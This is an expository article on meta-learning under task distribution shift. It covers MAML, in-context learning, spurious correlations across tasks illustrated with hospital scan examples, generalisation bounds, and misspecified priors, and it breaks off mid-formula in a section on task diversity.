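# Meta-learning under task distribution shift, and the spurious correlations it can induce

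## What is meta-learning, and what can go wrong between training and deployment?

Meta-learning, or "learning to learn", is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns how to learn new tasks by training on many others. Hospedales, Antoniou and colleagues (2020) trace the idea back to 1987 in their survey of the field, *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks*. Its first attraction is that it can reduce the data needed for a new task. For example, a system that has already learned hundreds of image-recognition tasks may learn the next one from a handful of labelled pictures.

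Meta-learning could also help in deployment, where systems often meet data unlike their training data, because a system that can learn on the spot might adjust. A Stanford AI Lab post gives the example of a handwritten character that could be a "2" with a loop or an old-fashioned "a". A model can settle on "a" if the same person's other characters show that they write "2" without a loop. To train a model to use this context, the researchers built training batches that each simulated a new writer. This approach is sensible as long as new writers differ from the training writers in roughly the ways that the training writers differ from each other.

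### From one dataset to many tasks

Ordinary supervised learning starts from one dataset $D$ of inputs with their correct answers. Training searches for the parameters $\theta$ (the weights of a neural network, say) that make the error $\mathcal{L}$ on that dataset as small as possible:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \mathcal{L}(D;\theta,\omega)$$

Here $\omega$ stands for everything about how to learn that the designer fixed before training, such as the network's architecture, its starting weights and the size of each training step. The designer assumes that new examples will come from the same distribution as the training examples, and so expects the trained model to work on them.

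In meta-learning, $\omega$ is itself learned. A task now means a dataset together with a measure of error, and tasks come from a task distribution, $p(\mathcal{T})$, which differs from the distribution of examples within a task. Suppose a developer wants a system that detects a lung disease and can adapt to any hospital. Each hospital is a task. The task distribution is over hospitals, and the distribution within each task is over that hospital's patients.

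The data of each training task fall into two parts. The context (many authors write "support set") holds the examples from which the system is to learn the task, and the query examples test whether it has. In the invented case the context is a hundred scans from a hospital's archive, some of them with a confirmed diagnosis, and the query is the scan of a new patient. An inner loop learns one task from its context. An outer loop looks at the errors on the queries and changes $\omega$, so that the inner loop does better next time. In the notation of Hospedales and colleagues, slightly simplified, training on $M$ tasks solves

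$$\omega^* = \arg\min_\omega \sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathcal{L}^{\text{meta}}\big(\theta_i^*(\omega),\, D_i^{\text{query}}\big), \quad \text{where} \quad \theta_i^*(\omega) = \arg\min_\theta \mathcal{L}^{\text{task}}\big(\theta,\omega, D_i^{\text{context}}\big)$$

For each training task, meta-learning uses the way of learning $\omega$ to find the parameters that best fit the context, then measures their error on the task's query examples. It picks the $\omega$ that minimizes the total error over all the training tasks.

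The queries are separate from the context, so the objective rewards ways of learning that generalise within a task. It gives less assurance of generalisation across tasks, because the sum covers only the training tasks, which stand in for whatever tasks come later. *Learnable Loss Geometries with Mirror Descent*, a 2025 paper on meta-learning methods, says the field's key premise is that the tasks share related model structures or data distributions. If the tasks in deployment break that premise, a low sum is little evidence that the model will do well on them.

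### Three families of meta-learner

*Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) introduced the best-known method, MAML, which learns a starting point for training. The outer loop chooses initial weights $\theta$, and the inner loop takes one or a few ordinary training steps from there. With one step of size $\alpha$ on task $i$, the weights become $\theta_i' = \theta - \alpha\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_i(f_\theta)$, where $f_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$. The outer loop adjusts $\theta$ to minimise $\sum_i \mathcal{L}_i(f_{\theta_i'})$, the error after the step. This requires computing how a change in $\theta$ would change the result of the step, which means differentiating through the step's own gradient. The resulting network is easy to fine-tune. In deployment, it takes the same few steps on a new task's context and is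 then ready to use.

In memory-based meta-learning, a network adapts to a new task through its activations, without changing its weights. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss et al., 2025) describes training a recurrent network or transformer this way as a cycle of four steps: clear the network's memory, draw a task, generate a sequence of data from that task, and adjust the weights to better predict each next item. This cycle is the outer loop, and the weights change only there. The inner loop is the updating of the network's activations as it reads the sequence. For example, if each task is a coin with its own bias, and all biases are equally likely, the best possible forecast of another head after $n$ flips with $h$ heads is $(h+1)/(n+2)$. A well-trained network comes close to computing this. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega,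 Wang et al., 2019) gives the general theory, in which such training pushes the network towards the Bayes-optimal learner, which has the lowest possible average error if tasks come from the training distribution. That learner averages the forecasts implied by all the training tasks, giving more weight to tasks that were more common in training and that better fit the data so far.

In a third family, the outer loop tunes or selects whole learners. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) proposed population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) summarises the method as follows. At fixed intervals, the outer loop measures each learner's performance, replaces the worst fifth with copies from the best fifth, then randomly perturbs every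 learner's settings, such as the learning rate. The copies include the weights, so the outer loop selects directly for what the learners have learned as well as for how they learn. The learners may all be working on a single task, in which case the outer loop compares stretches of training on it. More ambitious outer loops search for the learning rule itself. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) describes a rule for learning from rewards that was found this way.

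Language models have made memory-based learning the most familiar of the three. In-context learning means learning a task from examples in the input, with no change to the network's weights. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) treats it as an inner loop that runs within a single document or prompt, while pretraining over many documents is the outer loop. On this view, any training sequences in which earlier material helps to predict later material will produce some in-context learning, even if nobody set up the training as meta-learning.

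The counterpart of in-context learning is in-weights learning, in which a model answers from what its weights already store, without using the context. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) models the two as separate predictors, one that sees only the query and one that uses only the labels in the context, with a switch that picks whichever should do better on the input. The switch favours the in-weights predictor for inputs that recur often in training, and the in-context predictor for rare inputs whose answers the context supplies. The two can be hard to tell apart from a model's outputs, because both give right answers on familiar material. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) separates them with two kinds of prompt: prompts made of rare symbols, where only the context contains the answer,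 and prompts made of common symbols, where the context lacks the answer. A meta-learner that can do well enough using only its weights may never learn to use the context.

### New examples and new kinds of task

Two kinds of mismatch can arise between training and deployment. The first occurs within a known task, for example when one of the training hospitals starts to admit older patients and the scans change. Krueger and colleagues divide this kind into covariate shift, in which the inputs change, and concept shift, in which the right answer for a given input changes.

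The second mismatch is task shift, in which the tasks in deployment come from a different distribution than the tasks in training. For example, the training hospitals might all be large and urban, while the customers are rural clinics. A new hospital from the same distribution as the training hospitals is not a task shift, because the system was trained to handle unfamiliar hospitals. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, study task shift in a simple setting where each task is a linear function, represented by a direction in space. They train on directions within a certain angle of a fixed axis and test on directions outside that angle.

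A meta-learner can be robust to one mismatch but not the other. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) analyses a simplified transformer that learns linear functions from its context. The transformer handles a shift in the functions well if its prompts are long enough, but it cannot fully handle a shift in the inputs. The new functions are still linear, so the learning method the transformer acquired still works on them. How well a meta-learner handles new tasks depends largely on whether they need a different kind of learning from the training tasks.

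### Spurious correlations, within a task and across tasks

The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that researchers use the term "spurious correlation" loosely. In *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues (2024) call a feature spurious when it predicts the label without being causally related to it, so that the correlation may fail at test time. For comparing levels, it is easier to define a spurious correlation by its consequences, as a relation that predicts the answer in training but does not hold in deployment. Under this definition, whether a relation is spurious depends on where the system is deployed.

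Hospital scans are a well-documented case. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai, where 34.2% of the images were labelled as pneumonia, and the National Institutes of Health, where 1.2% were. A network could tell from the image alone which system it came from in more than 99.9% of cases, helped by the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture. The pneumonia detector scored 0.931 on new images from the same two systems and 0.815 on images from a third. (The score is the chance that the model ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random one without; 0.5 is guessing.)

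That drop could have had other causes, so the researchers also built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospital systems. When both systems had the same pneumonia rate, the detector scored 0.739 on images from those systems and 0.732 on images from elsewhere. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the other system, it scored 0.899 and 0.641. This is fairly direct evidence that the network relied more on an image's origin when origin better predicted pneumonia, and that this reliance hurt its performance elsewhere. Later models had the same problem. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports that detectors lost half their predictive performance at new hospital systems, and *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity*, from August 2026, still describes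 reliance on wrong cues as a major concern.

In meta-learning, spurious correlations can also occur in higher-order statistics, which are regularities that hold across tasks, episodes or time steps and can't be seen in one task's data. According to *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023), memory-based learners pick up regularities of the task distribution by training on it, even without task labels.

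Each of the invented hospitals now has two scanners, one of which leaves a small mark on its images. In half of the training hospitals, the marking scanner is in the emergency ward. It takes 20% of the scans, and 90% of the marked scans show disease, compared with 10% of the unmarked ones. In the other half, the marking scanner is used for routine check-ups. It takes 80% of the scans, and 10% of the marked scans show disease, compared with 90% of the unmarked ones.

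When scans are pooled in equal numbers from each hospital, the mark alone doesn't help with diagnosis, because 26% of both marked and unmarked scans show disease. An ordinary classifier that sees one scan at a time gains nothing from the mark unless something else in the image identifies the hospital. Within any single hospital, though, the mark alone gives the right diagnosis 90% of the time, compared with 74% for calling everyone healthy. A meta-learner can exploit this by using the diagnoses in the context to infer whether the mark indicates disease or health at that hospital, then applying that to the query.

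This is a within-task spurious correlation if the hospital later swaps its two scanners. The context still comes from before the swap, so a learner that relies only on the mark is now right 10% of the time. A simple fix is to give the learner scans taken and diagnosed after the swap.

The cross-task version is harder to see. In the training hospitals, the mark signals disease when few scans in the archive carry it and health when many do. A learner that has absorbed this pattern can use the number of marks in the context to infer what the mark signals, without using any diagnoses. A single hospital's data can't reveal the pattern, because each hospital has only one share of marked scans and one direction of association. Suppose the system is then deployed at a specialist chest hospital, where the marking scanner stands in the main ward and takes 80% of the scans, and 90% of those show disease.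 A learner that relies on the count will wrongly treat the mark as a sign of health.

How much diagnoses from the new hospital help depends on how often training hospitals broke the pattern. Suppose that 99 in 100 training hospitals with many marks followed it. A Bayes-optimal learner that uses only the mark starts at odds of 99 to 1 in favour of the wrong direction. Each typical diagnosis from the new hospital divides those odds by nine (0.9 divided by 0.1), so the learner is still wrong after two and right after three. If every training hospital followed the pattern, no number of diagnoses would be enough. Real networks only approximate this ideal, and may do better or worse. Either way, the fault is in how the model learned to learn, and an up-to-date context does not remove it. Tests on held-out hospitals from the training distribution would not reveal it either, because the pattern holds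 there too.

There is some experimental evidence that what a learner picks up from one task can hurt its performance on another. In *Hacking Task Confounder in Meta-Learning*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2023) drew 400 image-classification tasks, 300 for training and 100 for testing, and trained a network with MAML. They then measured whether first adapting the network to a training task raised or lowered its error on a test task. The effects grew more positive as training went on, but some pairs always showed harm. The researchers attribute this harm to "task confounders", features that matter for one task and that the learner wrongly carries over to another. The measurements establish the harm, but this explanation is less certain because it relies on a theorem about two binary tasks that share no causal features.

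When does meta-learning reduce the mismatch between training and deployment, rather than just move it from examples to tasks? How do learners that exploit regularities across tasks come to rely on ones that fail in deployment?

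## Does meta-learning remove distribution shift or move it up a level?

An ordinary classifier fails at a new hospital if it relies on something that is different there. A meta-learner trained on many hospitals has been trained on such differences, and it can use the new hospital's context to work out how this one differs. Its designer doesn't need to know in advance what will change. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (Eastwood, Robey and colleagues, 2022) starts from the same idea, that the shifts in the training data are evidence about which shifts are likely later. The paper points out that the usual alternative is to assume that only one type of shift can happen, such as covariate shift, in which only the inputs change. Such assumptions are hard to justify and impossible to test when nobody knows what causes the shifts.

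Meta-learning also makes a weaker assumption than training on pooled data does. *Learning with Limited Samples* (Chen, Jose and colleagues, 2022) compares it with joint learning, which trains one model on the pooled data of all tasks. Joint learning works only if a single set of weights suits every task, whereas meta-learning needs a single way of learning that suits every task. In the previous section's example, no fixed rule about the scanner's mark is right for both kinds of hospital, but checking what the mark means at each hospital works for both.

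The argument that meta-learning doesn't remove distribution shift is that its guarantee has the same form as in ordinary learning, with tasks in place of examples. Chen and colleagues define the goal as good performance on a new task drawn at random from the same distribution as the training tasks, but deployment tasks may come from a different one. *Transfer Meta-Learning* (Jose, Simeone and Durisi, 2020) gives the example of a personalised health app trained on users whose health profiles differ from those of the population that later uses it.

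Tasks are also much scarcer than examples. A hundred hospitals with a thousand scans each provide 100,000 examples, but only 100 draws from the distribution over hospitals. If a peculiarity affects 1% of hospitals, there is a 37% chance that none of the 100 sampled hospitals has it.

Both views can be right. Whether moving distribution shift up a level is worthwhile depends on how much error remains afterward and where that error comes from.

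### Three parts of the error in deployment

Suppose that a meta-learner has trained on $M$ tasks with $n$ examples each, and has settled on a way of learning $\omega$. Its developer knows the training error $\hat{L}(\omega)$, which is the average error on those examples after the inner loop has learned from them. What the developer wants to know is $L'(\omega)$, the average error on new examples from deployment tasks. Let $A(\omega)$ be the average training error over the whole training distribution, including tasks that the developer never sampled, and let $A'(\omega)$ be the same average over the deployment distribution. Then

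$$L' = \hat{L} + \underbrace{(L' - A')}_{\text{within-task}} + \underbrace{(A - \hat{L})}_{\text{few tasks}} + \underbrace{(A' - A)}_{\text{task shift}}$$

The within-task part exists because $n$ examples only partly reveal a task, and the few-tasks part exists because $M$ tasks only partly reveal the task distribution. The task-shift part would remain even if the developer knew the training task distribution perfectly. Jose and colleagues treat the few-tasks and task-shift parts as a single "environment-level" gap, but distinguishing them is useful because only the few-tasks part shrinks when the developer collects more tasks from the same distribution.

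Many meta-learners, MAML among them, deal with the within-task part by measuring the training error on separate query examples. Jose and Simeone (2021), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Meta-Learning and Applications*, prove that the average gap between training and deployment error is then at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{M}\, I(\omega; \text{training data})}$$

as long as there is no task shift. Here $\sigma^2$ limits how widely the loss can vary, and $I$ is the mutual information, a measure of how strongly the chosen $\omega$ depends on the particular training data. A meta-learner that has memorised its training tasks has a high $I$ and a weak guarantee.

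The transfer bound of Jose and colleagues covers the case with task shift. If all the training data come from the training distribution, and the training error comes from the same examples that the inner loop learned from, it reads

$$\big|\mathbb{E}[L' - \hat{L}]\big| \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sqrt{2\sigma^2\big(\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P') + I(\omega; D_i)\big)} \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{T}\sim p'}\!\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\sqrt{2\delta_{\mathcal{T}}^2\, I(\theta; z_j \mid \mathcal{T})}\right]$$

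The last sum bounds the within-task part. It measures how strongly the inner loop's final weights $\theta$ depend on any single example $z_j$, and $\delta_{\mathcal{T}}^2$ is the counterpart of $\sigma^2$ for task $\mathcal{T}$. The term $I(\omega; D_i)$ measures how strongly $\omega$ depends on the data $D_i$ of any one training task. For a well-designed meta-learner, both dependences weaken as $n$ and $M$ grow.

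The divergence term does not fade. $P$ is the distribution of whole datasets in training (draw a task, then draw $n$ examples from it), and $P'$ is the same for deployment. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P') = \mathbb{E}_{D\sim P}\left[\log\frac{P(D)}{P'(D)}\right]$$

is the average, over datasets from training, of the log of how many times likelier such a dataset is in training than in deployment. The number of training tasks appears nowhere in it. Collecting more tasks gives a better picture of $P$, but it changes neither $P$ nor $P'$. With unlimited tasks and unlimited examples, the bound settles at $\sqrt{2\sigma^2\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P')}$.

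Suppose every training hospital is urban, half of the deployment hospitals are rural, and urban and rural datasets are always distinguishable. Urban datasets are then twice as likely in training as in deployment, so the divergence is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If the loss runs from 0 to 1, $\sigma^2$ is at most 1/4 and the bound settles at 0.59, whether there are ten thousand urban training hospitals or a hundred thousand. A learner that is perfect at urban hospitals and always wrong at rural ones has a gap of 0.5, so the bound is fairly close. If 99% of the deployment hospitals are rural, the divergence is 4.6 and the bound is 1.5, which is useless because the loss cannot exceed 1. If all of them are rural, the divergence is infinite and the theorem doesn't apply.

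Data from the deployment distribution do help. In the general version of the bound, the developer has some tasks from each distribution and gives the training-distribution tasks a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. With unlimited data, the bound reduces to $\alpha\sqrt{2\sigma^2\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P')}$. Setting $\alpha$ to zero removes this term, but the meta-learner then learns only from the deployment tasks, so the part of the bound that comes from having few tasks grows.

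This is an upper bound, so a large divergence can be harmless. For example, if rural clinics store their images in a different file format, the two distributions are far apart, but the difference doesn't affect a learner that ignores the format.

### The same assumption in domain generalisation

Domain generalisation is a neighbouring field in which a model trains on data from several domains, such as hospitals or camera traps, and then has to work in new ones, often without any context to learn from. Eastwood and colleagues look for a predictor $f$ that does well in most domains. Writing $R^e(f)$ for its error in domain $e$, they solve

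$$\min_{f,\,t}\; t \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr_{e\sim Q}\big(R^e(f)\le t\big)\ge\alpha$$

where $Q$ is a distribution over domains and $\alpha$ is now the share of domains in which the error must stay below $t$. They prove that a developer can estimate the threshold $t$ from training domains with two inaccuracies. One vanishes as the number of examples per domain grows, and the other as the number of domains grows. These correspond to the within-task and few-tasks parts above. There is no counterpart to the task-shift part, because the theorem assumes that training and deployment domains are independent draws from the same $Q$.

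The researchers concede that this is rarely true, since hospitals share funders and service providers. They suggest making it closer to true by changing how developers collect data. A developer would pick 100 US hospitals at random, label data from them, train with the desired $\alpha$, and deploy to all US hospitals, where the system should succeed with probability of about $\alpha$. As in opinion polling, random selection protects against an unrepresentative sample, though not against hospitals that open or change afterwards.

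Eastwood and colleagues tested their method on iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs, where the assumption is doubtful. They trained on 243 cameras and tested on 48 others, which they note may not come from the same distribution because test domains in this family of benchmarks tend to be harder. With $\alpha = 0.9$, their method had an average loss of 0.98, against 1.31 for ordinary training on the pooled data. At the 90th percentile of cameras, the losses were 1.81 and 2.73. The method therefore seems to tolerate some departure from its assumption, although 48 cameras are a small sample for judging the tail of a distribution.

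Arjovsky (2019), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, makes the same assumption and works out what an ideal Bayesian meta-learner would do with it. This learner starts with a "meta-prior", a prior over possible task distributions $\mathcal{P}$. Training data narrow down which task distribution is the true one, and the context then narrows down which of its tasks the learner is facing:

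$$p(\mathcal{T}\mid\text{training data, context}) = \int p(\mathcal{T}\mid\mathcal{P},\text{context})\; p(\mathcal{P}\mid\text{training data, context})\; d\mathcal{P}$$

The meta-prior matters little when there are enough training tasks, but it largely determines the result when there are few. Arjovsky argues that standard design choices supply a poor meta-prior. Network architecture restricts which tasks are possible but not how they relate to each other, and those relations are sometimes the crucial information. For example, two environments can be enough to determine whether $X$ causes $Y$ or $Y$ causes $X$, if the learner can assume that exactly one of $p(Y\mid X)$ and $p(X\mid Y)$ is the same in both.

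MAML's meta-prior is, in effect, that every task has a good solution a few steps from a shared starting point. But suppose a misleading feature predicts the label with different strengths in two training environments. The shared starting point then reflects a strength between the two, which helps little if the strength in deployment is far outside that range.

From this, Arjovsky conjectures that for an important class of AI problems, it is futile to take methods that work for independent examples and apply them to tasks. The derivation supports a narrower conclusion, that with few training tasks, much depends on assumptions about how tasks are related. Arjovsky acknowledges that more tasks would solve this problem, but also raises dependence between tasks, which more tasks would not solve. For example, a recommendation system's decisions change how its users behave later, so today's environments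 help produce tomorrow's.

### What impossibility arguments prove

Albuquerque, Monteiro and colleagues (2019) observe in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Distribution Matching* that for any fixed predictor, one can define a distribution on which it does badly. The same is true of a learner that is given a context, because once it has read the context and settled on its answers, one can construct a task that agrees with the context but contradicts those answers on every other input. Eastwood and colleagues add that worst-case training, which a later section discusses, cannot cover all possible domains either, unless something restricts how domains may differ.

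These arguments prove that every learner needs some assumption about the tasks it will encounter. Ordinary learning from a single dataset needs assumptions too, which the designer builds into the architecture and training procedure, so the arguments give no reason to prefer it. They also don't show how likely failure is, because the task that defeats a given learner exists in theory but may never occur in a hospital.

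Some unseen tasks are safer than others. If a new hospital's patients are a mixture of the patients at the training hospitals, and the same rule connects scans to disease everywhere, then a model's error there is the average of its errors at the training hospitals, weighted by their shares of the mixture. Albuquerque and colleagues extend this to domains close to such a mixture. Their bound on the error in a new domain adds three terms to this weighted average: the distance $\gamma$ from the new domain to the nearest mixture, the largest distance $\epsilon$ between any two training domains, and the amount by which the correct labelling rule differs.

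They conclude that developers should collect data covering more of the space of possible domains, because a new domain is then more likely to lie near a blend of old ones. But in their bound, an unusual training domain can lower $\gamma$ and raise $\epsilon$. They therefore train a network to represent the data so that the domains are hard to tell apart. This doesn't help when the labelling rule changes, such as when a scanner's mark switches from indicating disease to indicating health. Handling that kind of change requires labelled examples from the new task or some knowledge of how such rules vary.

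### The best learner for the training tasks

Meta-learning can supply that knowledge, because the outer loop learns an assumption about future tasks from past ones. To see which assumption, we can think of a learner as a table with one row for each combination of context and query, and an answer in each row. Its average error over the training distribution is the sum of the rows' expected errors, each weighted by how often the row comes up. The answer in one row doesn't affect the error in another, so choosing the best answer for each row separately minimizes the average error.

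The best answer for a given context comes from using Bayes' rule to weight the tasks that could have produced that context, with the training task distribution as the prior. An ideally meta-trained learner is therefore Bayes-optimal for its training tasks, as in the theory of Ortega and colleagues.

"Ideally" here means that the network is flexible enough to represent the table, training finds the minimum, and there are enough training tasks to stand in for their distribution. *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Epistemic Uncertainty in Bayesian Meta-learning* (Jose, Park and Simeone, 2021) compares the lowest average loss that any decision rule could reach with a limited number of training tasks to the loss of a rule that already knows the true task. The difference never grows when the learner gets more tasks or more examples per task. Under suitable conditions, its two components shrink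 roughly as $\log M/M$ and $\log n/n$. The result requires a well-specified model, meaning that the new task comes from the family the learner considers.

Rows that never appear in training have zero weight, so the training objective doesn't determine their answers. A real network's answers there depend on its architecture and on how training went, and some transformers do better on new tasks than the Bayes-optimal learner for their training tasks, as the next section describes. The Bayes-optimal learner is still useful for studying how much a wrong assumption hurts performance, because the effect can be calculated exactly.

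Let each task be to estimate an unknown mean $\mu$ from $n$ observations with noise of variance 1. Across the training tasks, $\mu$ follows a normal distribution with centre 0 and variance 0.1. A learner that ignores the other tasks would use the plain average $\bar{x}$ of its observations, which has a mean squared error of $1/n$ on any task. The Bayes-optimal learner pulls the average towards the centre:

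$$\hat{\mu} = w\bar{x}, \qquad w = \frac{0.1}{0.1 + 1/n}, \qquad \text{mean squared error} = (1-w)^2\mu^2 + \frac{w^2}{n}$$

Jose and Simeone describe a common meta-learning method that does the same thing for linear models. The inner loop minimises its error on the context plus a penalty for distance from a central value, which the outer loop learns.

With five observations, $w$ is 1/3. On the training distribution, the learned prior has a mean squared error of 0.067, compared with 0.2 for the plain average. On a task whose mean is 1, the learned prior's error is 0.47, more than twice that of the plain average. Nearly all of that error comes from bias, since the estimates centre on 0.33 when the true mean is 1. With 100 observations, the bias falls from 0.67 to 0.09, and the prior hardly matters on either kind of task.

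| Observations | Plain average, any task | Learned prior, training tasks | Learned prior, task with mean 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.091 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.067 | 0.47 |
| 20 | 0.050 | 0.033 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.0091 | 0.017 |

With a single observation, even the wrong prior beats the plain average, because one noisy observation is worth so little.

The error in the example also has three corresponding parts. Suppose the learner knows the variance of the task means but has to estimate their centre from ten training tasks with five observations each. Its expected error on a task with mean 1 is 0.48. Of this, 0.067 comes from having only five observations of the new task, 0.013 from having only ten training tasks, and 0.4 from the shift. With ten thousand training tasks, the 0.013 falls almost to zero, but the 0.4 does not change.

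The divergence in the transfer bound of Jose and colleagues can grow even as the learner's error falls. Suppose the whole distribution of task means moves up by 1 in deployment. The divergence between datasets is then $\tfrac{1}{2}\,n/(1+0.1n)$, which is 1.7 for five observations and 4.5 for a hundred. If the loss is capped, so that the theorem applies, the divergence adds 0.91 times the cap to the bound at five observations and 1.5 times the cap at a hundred. The learner's error falls from 0.51 to 0.017 over the same range. A longer context raises the divergence because deployment datasets become easier to recognize, but the same information lets the learner adapt. The divergence is a fair measure of how different the tasks are, but it does not account for how much of that difference a learner can recover from.

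### Priors that exclude the truth

Recovery is possible in the normal example because the prior gives every value of $\mu$ some probability, however small. Suppose instead that the training tasks had means spread uniformly between −1 and 1, and that the new task has a mean of 2. A Bayes-optimal learner gives no weight to means above 1, so its estimate approaches 1 but never exceeds it, and its error is at least 1 however much data it sees. The invented hospital example in the previous section had the same problem when every training hospital followed the pattern in the marks.

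Between these extremes are priors that allow for the truth but give it far too little probability. If the prior gives the true task even a small probability (a "grain of truth"), enough evidence will eventually outweigh the prior. *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (Simchowitz, Tosh et al., 2021) studies what happens when the learner has limited time, using bandit problems. In these, a learner repeatedly chooses one of several actions, sees only that action's reward, and tries to collect as much reward as it can in $H$ rounds. For example, a news site recommending articles to a new visitor may have only a handful of rounds before the visitor leaves.

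The main result concerns Thompson sampling, a standard method that draws one possible world from its current beliefs in each round and takes the action that would be best in that world. Let $\varepsilon$ be the total variation distance between the true prior and the one the learner uses, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two assign to any event. Let $B$ be the largest possible difference between the average rewards of the best and worst actions. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the wrong prior costs at most

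$$2H^2\varepsilon B$$

in expected total reward. The square comes from two separate effects. In any one round, the wrong prior leads to a different choice with probability of at most about $2\varepsilon$, so the chance that it makes a difference at some point in $H$ rounds is at most $2H\varepsilon$. Once the two courses of events have parted, the learner could lose up to $B$ in every round, or $HB$ in all.

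With ten rounds, average rewards between 0 and 1, and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the wrong prior lowers the expected total reward by at most 0.2 out of a possible 10. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ the bound is 10, which is no guarantee. The bound cannot be improved much in the worst case, since the paper constructs pairs of priors, with many actions to choose from, for which the loss is close to $H^2\varepsilon/2$. The paper also shows that the algorithm needs some stability. A learner that takes a particular action whenever its prior gives that action any chance of being the best can change its behaviour completely after a tiny change in the prior.

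Most cases will be milder than the worst case. If the centre of the normal prior above is off by 0.1, the total variation distance is already about 0.13, which is too large for the bandit bound to be useful over ten rounds. But the error in the estimation problem, with five observations, rises only from 0.067 to 0.071. The bandit bound is best read as a warning about short horizons, where a learner may act on its prior before it has enough evidence to correct it.

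For a learned prior, $\varepsilon$ can come from error in estimating the training distribution and from a difference between the training and deployment distributions. More training tasks reduce only the estimation error. Simchowitz and colleagues show that, for actions with yes-or-no rewards and independent success rates, the number of training tasks needed grows as the square of the number of actions and as $1/\varepsilon^2$. Together with the factor $H^2$, this means that doubling the number of rounds can require sixteen times as many training tasks for the same guarantee.

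A prior can also be wrong because the meta-learner cannot express the right one. In a simulation with six actions and ten rounds, the rewards of the first three actions were strongly correlated, as were those of the other three. A meta-learner that learned only the average reward of each action quickly beat a learner with a generic prior, but its performance levelled off well below that of a meta-learner that also learned the correlations. After 5,000 exploratory tasks, the second meta-learner performed about as well as a learner with the true prior.

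### When the moved problem is smaller

Whether meta-learning reduces the mismatch depends on what it is compared with. In the normal example, the best model that cannot adapt guesses 0 for every task, so its squared error on a task with mean $\mu$ is $\mu^2$. The meta-learner multiplies $\mu^2$ by $(1-w)^2$, which is 4/9 with five observations and less than 1/100 with a hundred, and adds a little noise. On a task with mean 1, its error with five observations is 0.47, against 1 for the fixed guess. The problem that meta-learning moves up a level is therefore clearly smaller than the one the fixed guess leaves, and it keeps shrinking as the context grows.

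The other alternative is to learn each new task from scratch. The plain average does this, and since it assumes nothing about the task distribution, a shift cannot hurt it. The learned prior beats it as long as the average of $\mu^2$ over the deployment tasks is below $2\times 0.1 + 1/n$. With five observations this threshold is 0.4, four times the value in training, so the prior still helps under a fairly large shift. Beyond that point, meta-learning has introduced a weakness that learning from scratch doesn't have. In practice, learning from scratch often fails with so little data, which is why people use meta-learning.

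These comparisons assume that the prior allows for the kinds of task met in deployment, and that the context comes from the same task as the query. If a hospital replaces its scanners after supplying its context, a longer context only makes the learner more confident in the wrong answer.

When the shift is a change in how common different tasks are, a developer can limit how high the average error could be in deployment. If no type of task is more than $k$ times as common in deployment as in training, and performance on each type stays the same, the average error in deployment is at most $k$ times the average error over the training distribution. Suppose rural clinics make up 5% of the training distribution and 50% of deployment, so $k$ is 10. A system with a 2% average error over the training distribution then has at most a 20% average error in deployment. If the training distribution includes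 no rural clinics, there is no such limit.

A developer can also widen the training distribution. If the task means in the normal example had a variance of 0.4 in training instead of 0.1, a learner with five observations would have an error of 0.2 on the task with mean 1, down from 0.47 and the same as the plain average's. On tasks from the original, narrower distribution, its error would rise from 0.067 to 0.1.

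## Can training on more varied tasks prepare a learner for new kinds of task?

A developer who knows which tasks are missing can easily add them to the training distribution, but it is harder to prepare a learner for kinds of task that nobody thought to include. Being Bayes-optimal for the training tasks does not help a learner with these new kinds, yet some real networks do well on tasks far from any they trained on.

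Much of the evidence comes from small transformers that learn linear functions from examples in their prompt. Each task is a list of weights $w$, one for each coordinate of the input $x$. The correct answer is $y = w\cdot x$, sometimes with random noise added. The transformer reads a series of inputs with their answers, then predicts the answer for one more input. Least squares, the textbook method for fitting a linear function, already solves this problem, but researchers study it because they can choose exactly which tasks to train on and can calculate how well an ideal learner would do.

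Researchers use "task diversity" for two different things: the number of training tasks, and how much of the space of possible tasks they cover.

### The number of training tasks

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, varied the number. They drew $M$ tasks with eight weights each from a normal distribution, trained a transformer on those tasks alone, and tested it on fresh tasks from the same normal distribution. They then compared its predictions with those of two ideal learners. The first is Bayes-optimal for the $M$ training tasks, so it averages their weights according to how well each task fits the context:

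$$\hat{w} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}\, w_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}}$$

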